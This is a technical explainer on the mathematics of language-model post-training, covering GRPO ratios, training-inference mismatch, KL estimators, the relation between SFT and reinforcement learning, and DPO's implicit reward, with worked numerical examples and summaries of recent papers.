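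Research papers contain the same confusion. *DeepTool* (2026) has almost the same sentence about clipping, although its β was 0, so its objective had no reference model to stay close to. *ShorterBetter* (2025) puts the reference model in the denominator of the clipped ratio. If its code follows the usual GRPO implementation, this is only a slip in the notation. Taken literally, the formula would give the example token a ratio of 0.36 / 0.20 = 1.8, well past the limit. For a token that started at a probability of 0.20, the objective would stop rewarding increases at 0.24, and new batches wouldn't change this unless the reference model was also updated.

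*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines "reference distribution" as the old policy's probabilities as the trainer computes them. The surest way to identify a copy is by when its weights change. A copy that changes with every batch is the old policy, whatever it is called.

### The copy in the generation engine

The engine's copy can have the same weights as the old policy and still give different probabilities. *FP8-RL* (2026) attributes this to differences in numerical precision, low-level code and how each program divides the computation across processors. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch* found that the difference was small on average but reached 1.0, the maximum possible, for a few tokens.

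Suppose the engine gave the example token a probability of 0.28 where the trainer computes 0.30. If the software uses the engine's number as π_old, the ratio at the first update is 0.30 / 0.28 = 1.07 instead of 1, a problem *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also points out. When the token's probability under the current policy reaches 0.36, the ratio is 1.29, which is past the clipping limit. If the software instead recomputes π_old in the trainer, the ratio starts at 1, but the objective doesn't account for the slightly different distribution that produced the replies.

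A common fix is to recompute π_old in the trainer and multiply each token's contribution by a second ratio, the trainer's probability for the token divided by the engine's. Here that weight is 1.07. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, typically at 2 according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, while masked importance sampling drops any token whose weight exceeds the cap. If the engine had given the token a probability of only 0.10, the weight would be 3, so truncation would reduce it to 2 and masking would drop the token. Hugging Face's trainer applies truncation by default when vLLM generates the replies.

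Killian (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the cap on a token's weight should depend on the token's probability. He found that the mismatch behaves like a random shift in a token's log-odds, with about the same spread for confident and unconfident tokens. A shift of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.10 to 0.155, a ratio of 1.55, but raises 0.90 only to 0.937, a ratio of 1.04. A weight of 1.5 is therefore ordinary for an improbable token but impossible for one at 0.90. Killian also found that raising very small weights to a minimum reduced accuracy on held-out problems, which is evidence against using the optional lower limit in Hugging Face's version.

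The engine may also be several updates behind the trainer. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this lag, which grows as the trainer updates, from the numerical difference, which stays roughly constant. The best correction depended on which was larger. When the engine ran in reduced precision, a newer method called score centering worked best by itself. When the engine received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering underperformed unless it was combined with importance sampling.

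*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) uses the engine's probabilities as π_old in one part of its objective, so that one number measures both the lag and the numerical difference. If a reply has a negative advantage and the average of log( π_old / π_θ ) over its tokens exceeds a threshold, the trainer ignores the reply's reward term. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, and the engine and the trainer can choose different parts for the same token. DeepSeek-AI therefore recorded the engine's choices and repeated them in training, and found this crucial for stability.

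Developers can also try to make the two programs agree exactly. Hugging Face reports that vLLM has achieved this, but that doing so made generation substantially slower as of November 2025.

### KL in the reward or in the loss

The KL penalty can enter at step 3, as part of the reward, or at step 5, as part of the loss. InstructGPT's developers subtracted it from the reward. There it is a number, like the reward model's score, and affects the update only by changing the advantages. GRPO puts it in the loss, where the trainer differentiates it directly. *DeepSeekMath* explains that this keeps the calculation of the advantages simple.

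The placement of the KL penalty also determines which copy is compared with the reference model. RLOO, described in Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, compares replies to the same prompt, as GRPO does, but puts the penalty in the reward. When RLOO uses a batch for several updates, it measures the KL divergence of the old policy from the reference, so the example token's log-ratio stays at log(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.405 for the whole batch. GRPO recomputes its KL term from the current policy at every update, so the term rises from 0.072 to 0.143.

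Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible reply, so developers estimate it from the sampled tokens. Three estimators are common, usually called k1, k2 and k3, and GRPO uses k3. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64, and the reference model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. The exact divergence is 0.069. Its derivative with respect to the policy's probability for the first token is 0.81, which is the gradient the penalty should have.

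| Estimator | Formula | Value if the first token is sampled | Value if the second is | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log( π_θ / π_ref ) | 0.588 | −0.223 | 0.069 | 0 |
| k2 | ½ ( log( π_θ / π_ref ) )² | 0.173 | 0.025 | 0.078 | 0.81 |
| k3 | π_ref / π_θ − log( π_ref / π_θ ) − 1 | 0.143 | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.69 |

Of k1, k2 and k3, only k2 has the right gradient, though its average value is slightly wrong. The other two have the right average value. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why the gradients differ in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The policy affects the average through both the value computed for each token and how often each token comes up, but differentiating the estimate in the loss accounts only for the first. For k1, that part of the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining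 the policy. Tang and Munos found several open-source projects that differentiate an estimate this way, including Hugging Face's and the code behind Tülu 3.

With k3, the trainer ends up minimising the divergence with its arguments swapped, D_KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ). This still holds the policy near the reference but changes the optimum. In the earlier two-reply example, where only the less probable reply earns a reward, the swap raises that reply's optimal probability from 0.40 to 0.45 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, it lowers it from above 0.999 to 0.92, so the policy would still give the unrewarded reply about 8 percent of the time.

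### DeepSeek's correction

According to DeepSeek-AI, k3 has a more serious problem when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. If the policy gives a token 0.01 and the reference gives it 0.20, the correct weight on that token's gradient is log(0.01 / 0.20), or −3.0. The weight from k3 is 1 − 0.20/0.01, or −19, and its size grows without limit as the policy's probability falls. When such a token is occasionally sampled, it therefore produces a very large update, which DeepSeek-AI reports can make training unstable.

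Its correction multiplies k3 by the ratio of the current policy to the old one:

(π_θ / π_old) · ( π_ref / π_θ − log( π_ref / π_θ ) − 1 )

At the first update on a batch, the ratio is 1 and the value of the term doesn't change, but its gradient does. By the product rule, the weight on ∇ log π_θ is now k3 plus the old weight, 1 − π_ref / π_θ. This sum simplifies to log( π_θ / π_ref ), which is the correct weight. For the rare token, the weight is 16.0 − 19 = −3.0. On later updates, the ratio also corrects for the old policy having generated the replies. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead reports the value of k3 but takes the gradient from k2, and notes that k2's gradient also becomes biased once the two policies differ.

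DeepSeek's gradient is correct for each token on its own, but a token also affects what comes after it. Suppose one opening word leads to sentences on which the policy and the reference agree, and another leads to sentences on which they differ widely. To reduce the divergence of the whole reply, training should make the second opening less common. Tang and Munos show that a token-by-token penalty in the loss leaves out this effect. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for the effect, because later penalties count against earlier tokens.

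### Experiments with the estimators

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3, each placed in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, with one update per batch.

| Estimator and place | Correct gradient for the whole reply? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No | Unstable |
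| k3 in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | No | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at three of the four values of β tested. k1 adds a gradient term that averages to zero, but the term's noise grows with β.

The rare token may explain why k3 failed in the reward. Since k3 is never negative, it penalizes the policy by 16.0 for producing a token that it already produces too rarely, and training makes the token even rarer. For the same token, k1 is −3.0, which acts as a bonus, so training makes the token more common.

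Shah and colleagues found that the combination with a correct gradient produced better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. GRPO's version was biased but trained stably, which may explain why the error went unnoticed for so long. Their main runs used replies of at most 1,024 tokens, far shorter than the replies of current reasoning models. Tang and Munos expect the correct gradient to matter most when the divergence is large, as in on-policy distillation.

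None of the four combinations has a correct gradient when the replies come from an older policy. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in a reply, and this product varies enormously. For example, a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of about 21,000. Shah and colleagues still found that a KL penalty could stabilise training when the engine ran well behind the trainer.

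## Is supervised fine-tuning a kind of reinforcement learning?

The gradient of SFT has the form of a policy gradient, the update used in reinforcement learning, but only with a reward that changes as the model learns. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, set the two gradients side by side. With signs chosen so that both point in the direction of the update, they are

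SFT: g = E[ ∇ log π_θ(y* | x) ], averaged over replies y* from a dataset

Reinforcement learning: g = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ], averaged over replies y from the policy

The gradients of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning are both averages of ∇ log π_θ over replies. SFT weights every reply in its dataset equally, while reinforcement learning weights each reply sampled from the policy by its reward or, in practice, its advantage.

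Suppose a policy can give three single-token replies to a prompt. One is wrong and has a probability of 0.6. The other two are correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the dataset contains the one with probability 0.1. The table shows how much one average update changes each reply's logit, the raw score that determines its probability.

| Training | Wrong reply (0.6) | Correct reply (0.3) | Correct reply in the dataset (0.1) |
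|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's reply | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| SFT on the policy's own correct replies | −0.60 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward 1 for any correct reply | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward 1/π for the dataset's reply only | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward 1 for the dataset's reply only | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |

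SFT pushes the dataset's reply up by 1 minus its probability, and pushes every other reply down by that reply's own probability. Reinforcement learning pushes each reply by its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward, up if the reward is above average and down if it is below.

### From imitation to negative advantages

Rejection sampling lies between SFT and reinforcement learning. Developers sample replies from the policy, keep the ones that pass a check and run ordinary SFT on them, as DeepSeek-AI did for R1's 600,000 reasoning samples. In the table, SFT on the policy's own correct replies gives the same pushes as reinforcement learning with a reward for any correct reply, multiplied by 2.5. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong replies add nothing to the policy gradient, so it equals the average of ∇ log π_θ over correct replies times the policy's success rate of 0.4.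 SFT uses the same average without the 0.4, so the first update has the same direction in both methods.

After that, the policy keeps changing while the rejection-sampling dataset stays fixed. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) shows the effect with an agent that chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. An agent that picks at random collects the data, and only the rewarded pulls go into the dataset, so two thirds of it are right pulls. SFT reproduces those proportions and stops at an average reward of 5/6, while the best policy always pulls right and gets 1. Qin and Springenberg attribute the shortfall to the missing failures, but fresh data would also help. If the trained agent collected and filtered a new dataset, the share of right pulls would rise to 4/5, and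 after another round to 8/9.

Algorithms such as GRPO also subtract the average reward, which gives wrong replies a negative advantage. Over the policy's own replies, the average of ∇ log π_θ is zero, so subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, though it does change the gradient for individual batches. Suppose a batch has three copies of the wrong reply and one copy of the correct reply that has probability 0.3. With rewards of 0 and 1, the pushes on the three scores are −0.15, +0.175 and −0.025, so training slightly lowers the score of the other correct reply, which the policy didn't sample. Subtracting the average reward changes the pushes to −0.19, +0.19 and 0.

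If every sampled reply to a hard question is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero and rejection sampling keeps nothing, but the policy can still learn from a worked solution in a dataset. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, pair each worked solution with a reply from the policy and train on the pair with DPO's loss. They show that the loss's gradient is the sum of a weighted SFT gradient on the solution and a policy gradient with a negative reward on the reply. Both terms have the same weight, which shrinks as the solution becomes more likely under the policy relative to the reply. They report that adding 128 randomly chosen solutions to a GRPO run matched earlier methods that used a full dataset of about 46,000.

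### The 1/π identity

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, go further and rewrite SFT itself as a policy gradient. They start with a sum over all possible replies in which only the dataset's reply counts, then multiply and divide by the policy's probability:

∇ log π_θ(y* | x) = Σ_y 1[y = y*] ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

= Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ( 1[y = y*] / π_θ(y | x) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

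The term 1[y = y*] is 1 for the dataset's reply and 0 for any other. The second line is an average over the policy's replies, with a reward of 1/π_θ for the dataset's reply and 0 for the rest. If the dataset's reply has a probability of 0.01, its reward is 100. In the table, the dataset's reply gets a reward of 10, and the pushes are the same as for SFT.

Wu and colleagues infer that this weight helps explain why SFT often generalises worse than reinforcement learning. They argue that when the model assigns a low probability to the dataset's reply, the weight becomes excessive, making the gradient very large and training unstable. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and calls SFT a degenerate form of reinforcement learning, with an extremely sparse reward and high variance.

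The identity is correct, but it doesn't support these conclusions. A reply with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100, but the policy would write it only once in a hundred attempts on average, so the weight averages out to 1. The variance would matter if developers sampled the reply from the policy, but SFT takes it from the dataset. The push on a token's score also never exceeds 1. It is 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.50 for a token with probability 0.5, so the less likely token gets about twice the push, not fifty times.

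The quantity 1/π_θ is also an odd reward, since it falls from 100 to 2 as the reply's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The average reward is the probability times its inverse, which is 1 for every policy, so changing the policy cannot raise it. The identity holds only because the policy gradient formula treats the reward as a constant.

This is a problem for attempts to unify the objectives as well as the gradients. Jiang and colleagues conclude that SFT and reinforcement learning both optimise one objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty. But if the reward is 1/π_θ, the average reward is always 1, so the optimal policy is the reference model and training should change nothing. The same derivation would make pre-training a kind of reinforcement learning, because pre-training uses the same loss as SFT.

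### What still differs

The most important remaining difference is who writes the replies. Zhao and colleagues make this the main division in their survey, ahead of the form of the loss. A dataset can contain replies that the policy would almost never write, while the policy's own replies show the mistakes it makes. In SFT, the model always predicts the next token after text from the dataset, but in use it continues its own text. Jiang and colleagues note that errors can compound as a result. If each of 100 steps has a 1 percent chance of taking the reply outside the kind of text the model was trained on, about 63 percent of replies will go outside it at some point.

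The methods also differ in which replies they make less probable. SFT lowers the probability of every reply except the dataset's, including the correct reply that started at 0.3 in the example. Reinforcement learning with a verifier raises the probability of both correct replies.

This affects how far the policy moves. If SFT continues until the dataset's reply has all the probability, the final policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Reinforcement learning with a very small KL penalty ends with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the two correct replies. Its divergence is log(1/0.4), or 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. This is one reason to expect reinforcement learning to disturb a model's other abilities less than SFT, although the gap would be smaller if the dataset contained replies that were already probable under the starting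 policy.

The two methods also minimise KL divergence in opposite directions. SFT minimises D_KL( P_data ‖ π_θ ), where P_data is the distribution of replies in the dataset. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises D_KL( π_θ ‖ π* ), where π* is the optimal policy. On-policy distillation uses the same direction as reinforcement learning, with a teacher as the target. Suppose the target gives two good replies a probability of 0.499 each and a bad one 0.002. One policy gives both good replies but also often gives the bad one (0.35, 0.35 and 0.30). Another gives almost only one of the good replies (0.98, 0.018 and 0.002). The first policy has the lower divergence in the SFT direction, while the second has the lower divergence in the reinforcement learning direction.

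| Direction | Policy that covers both good replies | Policy that favours one |
|---|---|---|
| D_KL( target ‖ policy ), as in SFT | 0.34 | 1.32 |
| D_KL( policy ‖ target ), as in reinforcement learning | 1.25 | 0.60 |

The divergence in SFT's direction penalises a policy mostly for missing good replies, while the divergence in the other direction penalises it mostly for giving bad ones. Both divergences are zero when the policy matches the target exactly, so the direction matters only when the network cannot match it.

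### Losses built on the connection

Wu and colleagues cancel the 1/π_θ weight by multiplying the SFT loss by the probability. For a whole reply, this gives reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the dataset's reply only. To avoid numerical problems, they apply the correction to each token instead and call the result dynamic fine-tuning (DFT):

L_DFT = −Σ_t sg( π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_1, …, y*_{t−1}) ) log π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_1, …, y*_{t−1})

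Here sg means that the trainer treats the probability as a constant. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.0099 instead of 0.99, while a token at 0.9 gets 0.09 instead of 0.10. With DFT, the model therefore learns little from tokens to which it assigns a very low probability.

They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. For the smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they also tried rejection sampling, generating four replies to each of 100,000 questions and keeping about 140,000 correct replies. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

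| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.92 |
| SFT | Dataset | 18.01 |
| DFT, one weight per reply | Dataset | 15.75 |
| DFT, one weight per token | Dataset | 31.58 |
| Rejection sampling with SFT | Starting model | 23.97 |
| Rejection sampling with DFT | Starting model | 35.43 |
| PPO | Current policy | 28.66 |
| GRPO | Current policy | 32.00 |

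The derivation gives one weight per reply, but weighting whole replies had almost no effect because the probability of a long reply is close to zero. Weighting each token separately worked very well, so something other than the derivation must explain its success. Wu and colleagues suggest that hard-to-predict tokens are often noise. Another possibility is that DFT makes the model's probabilities more extreme, which helps in a test that samples replies directly from those probabilities.

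DFT's advantage also depends on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14. A model can't learn a fact to which it assigns a low probability if the loss gives improbable tokens almost no weight. The data matter too. With a higher-quality dataset and three passes instead of one, SFT reached 29.16 on the mathematics benchmarks and DFT reached 38.19.

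Qin and Springenberg connect the objectives themselves, which is a stronger link than an identity between gradients. Let π_data be the model that wrote the dataset. (They call it the reference policy, although its role here is to supply the replies.) The policy's average reward equals the average of r · π_θ / π_data over replies from π_data. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive number u,

E[ r · π_θ / π_data ] ≥ E[ r log π_θ ] + constant

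With rewards of 0 and 1, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on successful replies. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from π_data. When u is 1, both sides of the inequality for u equal 1, but when u is 10, the right side is only 3.3.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT), which multiplies each reply's loss by q / π_data, where q is a slightly older copy of the policy. If q were the current policy, the gradient would be exactly the policy gradient, and in the lever example the agent would learn to always pull right. The weights can vary enormously for long replies, so iw-SFT clips them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead anchors q to the base model to keep training stable.

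Qin and Springenberg used iw-SFT to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples. The model scored 66.7 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 56.7 for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of only three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 64.1 against 60.6. They say a Gemini model wrote the examples, but they had no access to its weights, so they used the policy's starting checkpoint as π_data. That makes π_data a reference model in the usual sense, but the bound no longer strictly applies. When Wu and colleagues tested iw-SFT on five models, it beat SFT on four and did worse on Llama 3.2 3B (2.26 against 3.24). *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that iw-SFT behaved much like the paper's own method during training but ended with lower performance.

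### Experiments on generalisation

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT with RL on two tasks, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The SFT and RL runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same amount of compute. The table shows accuracy in percent under the new rules.

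| Task | Shared SFT checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The SFT model's fall from 80.8 to 1.3 percent suggests that it kept answering in compass directions, which would be wrong even if it could still follow the route. But SFT also did worse when only the images changed. After training on black cards, accuracy on red cards fell from 23.6 to 13.7 percent with SFT and rose to 41.2 percent with reinforcement learning.

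The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. In the reinforcement learning runs, a verifier commented on each answer and the model could try again. On the text card game, reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of verification, but by only 0.48 with one. The title also makes the two methods sound more like alternatives than they were. Reinforcement learning failed when it started from the base model because the model's replies were too unstructured to grade. When it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, it couldn't restore performance under the new rule.

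Better data may close some of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, proposes filtering the SFT data to improve generalisation. It also cites evidence that SFT on a stronger model's replies can outperform reinforcement learning in relatively small models. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this: rejection sampling with DFT, which used no fresh replies or negative advantages, scored higher than GRPO. However, they used one small model and both trained and tested it on mathematics, which is an easier test of generalisation than changing the rules between training and testing.

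In 2026, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested what reinforcement learning adds to SFT in their scrambled arithmetic. Besides the forward-only and backward-only models, they fine-tuned a third on a random mixture of both kinds of solution. All three scored about 80 percent on problems with two to five steps. They then trained each model with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The forward model levelled off at about 60 percent and the backward model at about 50, but the mixed model reached at least 95.

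After SFT, the mixed model used forward or backward reasoning at random, as in its training data. After reinforcement learning, it used forward reasoning for problems that called for it and backward reasoning for the others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge during reinforcement learning, so in this task the model had to learn both methods through SFT before it could learn to choose between them through reinforcement learning. Their main runs used one small model and at most 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so longer training or a larger model might still produce a method that the SFT data lacked.

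## Why is a language model trained on preferences called a reward model?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy with the loss function of a reward model, but replaces the reward model's score with a ratio of token probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

### Deriving the DPO loss

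The derivation starts from the formula that links a reward to its optimal policy π* under a KL penalty:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In RLHF, developers start with a reward and search for the policy that is optimal for it. Rafailov and colleagues read the formula the other way, so that any policy determines a reward for which it is already optimal. The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute for a language model. But the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt:

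r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) = β log( π*(y_better | x) / π_ref(y_better | x) ) + β log Z(x) − β log( π*(y_worse | x) / π_ref(y_worse | x) ) − β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so its two terms cancel. Putting the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_better | x) / π_ref(y_better | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_worse | x) / π_ref(y_worse | x) ) )

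The only substitution is in the second row of this table:

| | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for a pair | −log σ( r_better − r_worse ) | −log σ( r_better − r_worse ) |
| Reward r(x, y) | w · h, from a head with one output | β log( π_θ(y \| x) / π_ref(y \| x) ), the implicit reward |
| Result of training | A network that scores replies | A network that writes replies |
| Next step in RLHF | Reinforcement learning against the scores | None |

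DPO's loss has no separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the constraint keeping the policy near the reference enters only through π_ref. This makes the constraint weaker than it looks. If each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the policy can end up arbitrarily far from the reference at any β. An ordinary reward model can overfit in the same way, but the reinforcement learning stage that follows still penalizes the policy for its distance from the reference.

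### A pair at two points in training

Suppose β is 0.1. At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. Later, the log-ratio is −2 for the better reply and −12 for the worse one. The last row shows another policy with the same loss.

| Policy | Log-ratio, better reply | Log-ratio, worse reply | Implicit rewards | Preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
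| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Later | −2 | −12 | −0.2 and −1.2 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Alternative | +10 | 0 | 1.0 and 0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The loss starts at log 2 for every pair. By the second row, it has more than halved, but the policy is now about seven times less likely to write the better reply than at the start (e⁻² is 0.135) and about 163,000 times less likely to write the worse one. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, which is 10 in both of the last two rows.

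DPO's weight on this pair has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.269, because the implicit rewards now rank the replies correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

### Why better replies lose probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement, in which the preferred replies become less probable even as the loss falls steadily. This is surprising at first, because each update includes a push to raise the preferred reply's probability.

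Sometimes the fall is correct, because at the optimum a reply loses probability whenever its reward is below β log Z(x), even if it beat the other reply in its pair. Suppose three replies have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The optimal probabilities are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The reply with a reward of 1 beats the one with 0, but its probability still falls from 0.33 to 0.11 because the third reply is much better.

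In other cases, the probability goes to replies that nobody wanted. The model computes the probabilities of both replies in a pair with mostly the same weights, so an update that separates them can move both in the same direction. Suppose a model's hidden vector is a single number h, and its output head has weights of −2 for "poor", −3 for "awful" and 2 for "good". At h = 0, each word has a probability of one third. In the training pair, "poor" is preferred to "awful", and with the head's weights fixed, training can widen the gap between them only by raising h. At h = 0.5, the loss is lower, but the probabilities are 0.11 for "poor", 0.07 for "awful" and 0.82 for "good", so the model now mostly gives the opposite of the preferred answer.

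*Unintentional Unalignment* reports the same pattern in real models. Each run used DPO on a single prompt with one-token replies. When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the preferred one.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on both training and test data, and it also points to similarity between the two replies as an important cause. Preference datasets tend to contain pairs of similar replies because of how developers build them. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, several language models answered the same prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer.

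The logarithm creates a further asymmetry. If the better reply already has a probability of 0.6, its log-ratio can rise by at most 0.51, but the worse reply's log-ratio can fall without limit. Yan and colleagues mention the common criticism that the worse reply dominates DPO's loss. They considered this harmless for their method, which needs only a pull towards worked solutions. They also chose β between 0.001 and 0.1, lower than the 0.1 to 0.2 they describe as standard, partly because long reasoning produces much larger log-ratios.

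Displacement is therefore not always a problem, as *Unintentional Unalignment* acknowledges. But the DPO loss doesn't show where the lost probability went, and standard DPO never samples from the policy during training. In RLHF, the reward model scores what the policy currently writes, so a drift towards a third kind of reply would at least affect the reward.

### What the subtitle claims

Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, since such a difference changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. They prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log( π / π_ref ) for some language model π. A log-ratio can therefore represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model with a scalar head can.

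The theorem is about what a policy can represent, and training on a finite set of pairs may not find that policy. A DPO model is also still the same kind of network, one that outputs token probabilities. Getting a score for a finished reply requires running it through both the policy and the reference model, adding up the log-probabilities from each, and subtracting the reference model's total from the policy's.

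The score depends on which reference they use. Here are two replies to one prompt, scored with β = 0.1:

| Reply | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference A | Log-probability, reference B | Implicit reward with A | Implicit reward with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −50 | −60 | −45 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Second | −80 | −85 | −90 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

With the same policy, the first reply gets the higher reward under reference A and the lower reward under reference B. The phrase "the reward of this DPO model" is therefore incomplete without the name of the reference model.

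Any two language models with the same vocabulary define an implicit reward, even if neither was trained on preferences. Whether that reward predicts people's preferences is an empirical question.

### Tests of implicit against explicit reward models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same three starting models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Mistral. They measured how often each kind ranked a pair of replies correctly. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 percent of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower at most.

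They also tested how this gap affects a policy trained with iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new replies, a reward model labels them, and the policy trains on the resulting pairs. The starting policy, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma assistant, had a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 of 5.88 percent before DPO and 10.09 percent after the first round. Two more rounds raised it to 13.86 percent with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.13 percent with labels from the policy's own implicit reward. The training settings differed (one pass for the explicit models and two for DPO, at a lower learning rate), so the form of the reward may not account for the whole difference.

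In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause by training both kinds of reward model on the same pairs, starting from six assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy in percent, where random guessing scores 50.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
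| General chat | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did worse when the content was familiar but the wording was new. To isolate this effect in a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained both kinds of model to prefer the replies that agree. Both kinds of model ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100 percent, while the implicit ones scored about 2 percent. A model that had learned nothing would score 50 percent, so training had reversed the implicit models' ranking of the paraphrases.

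Razin and colleagues explain how this can happen. Replies with similar meanings have similar hidden vectors, so training that raises the score w · h for one reply also raises it for the others. An implicit reward rises only if particular tokens become more probable. That leaves less probability for the other tokens that could appear in the same place, including the opening words of a paraphrase. In a simplified case with frozen hidden vectors and one-token replies, they prove that an implicit reward model's accuracy stays at exactly 50 percent on tokens it hasn't trained on.

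Other researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones because they must learn to write good replies as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the correct route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0, but never produced a correct route. A model can score a correct reply higher than an incorrect one and still be very unlikely to produce it. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 requires a log-ratio difference of 10, or a factor of about 22,000. If a correct reply starts with a probability of 10⁻¹², its probability can increase by that factor and still be only about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

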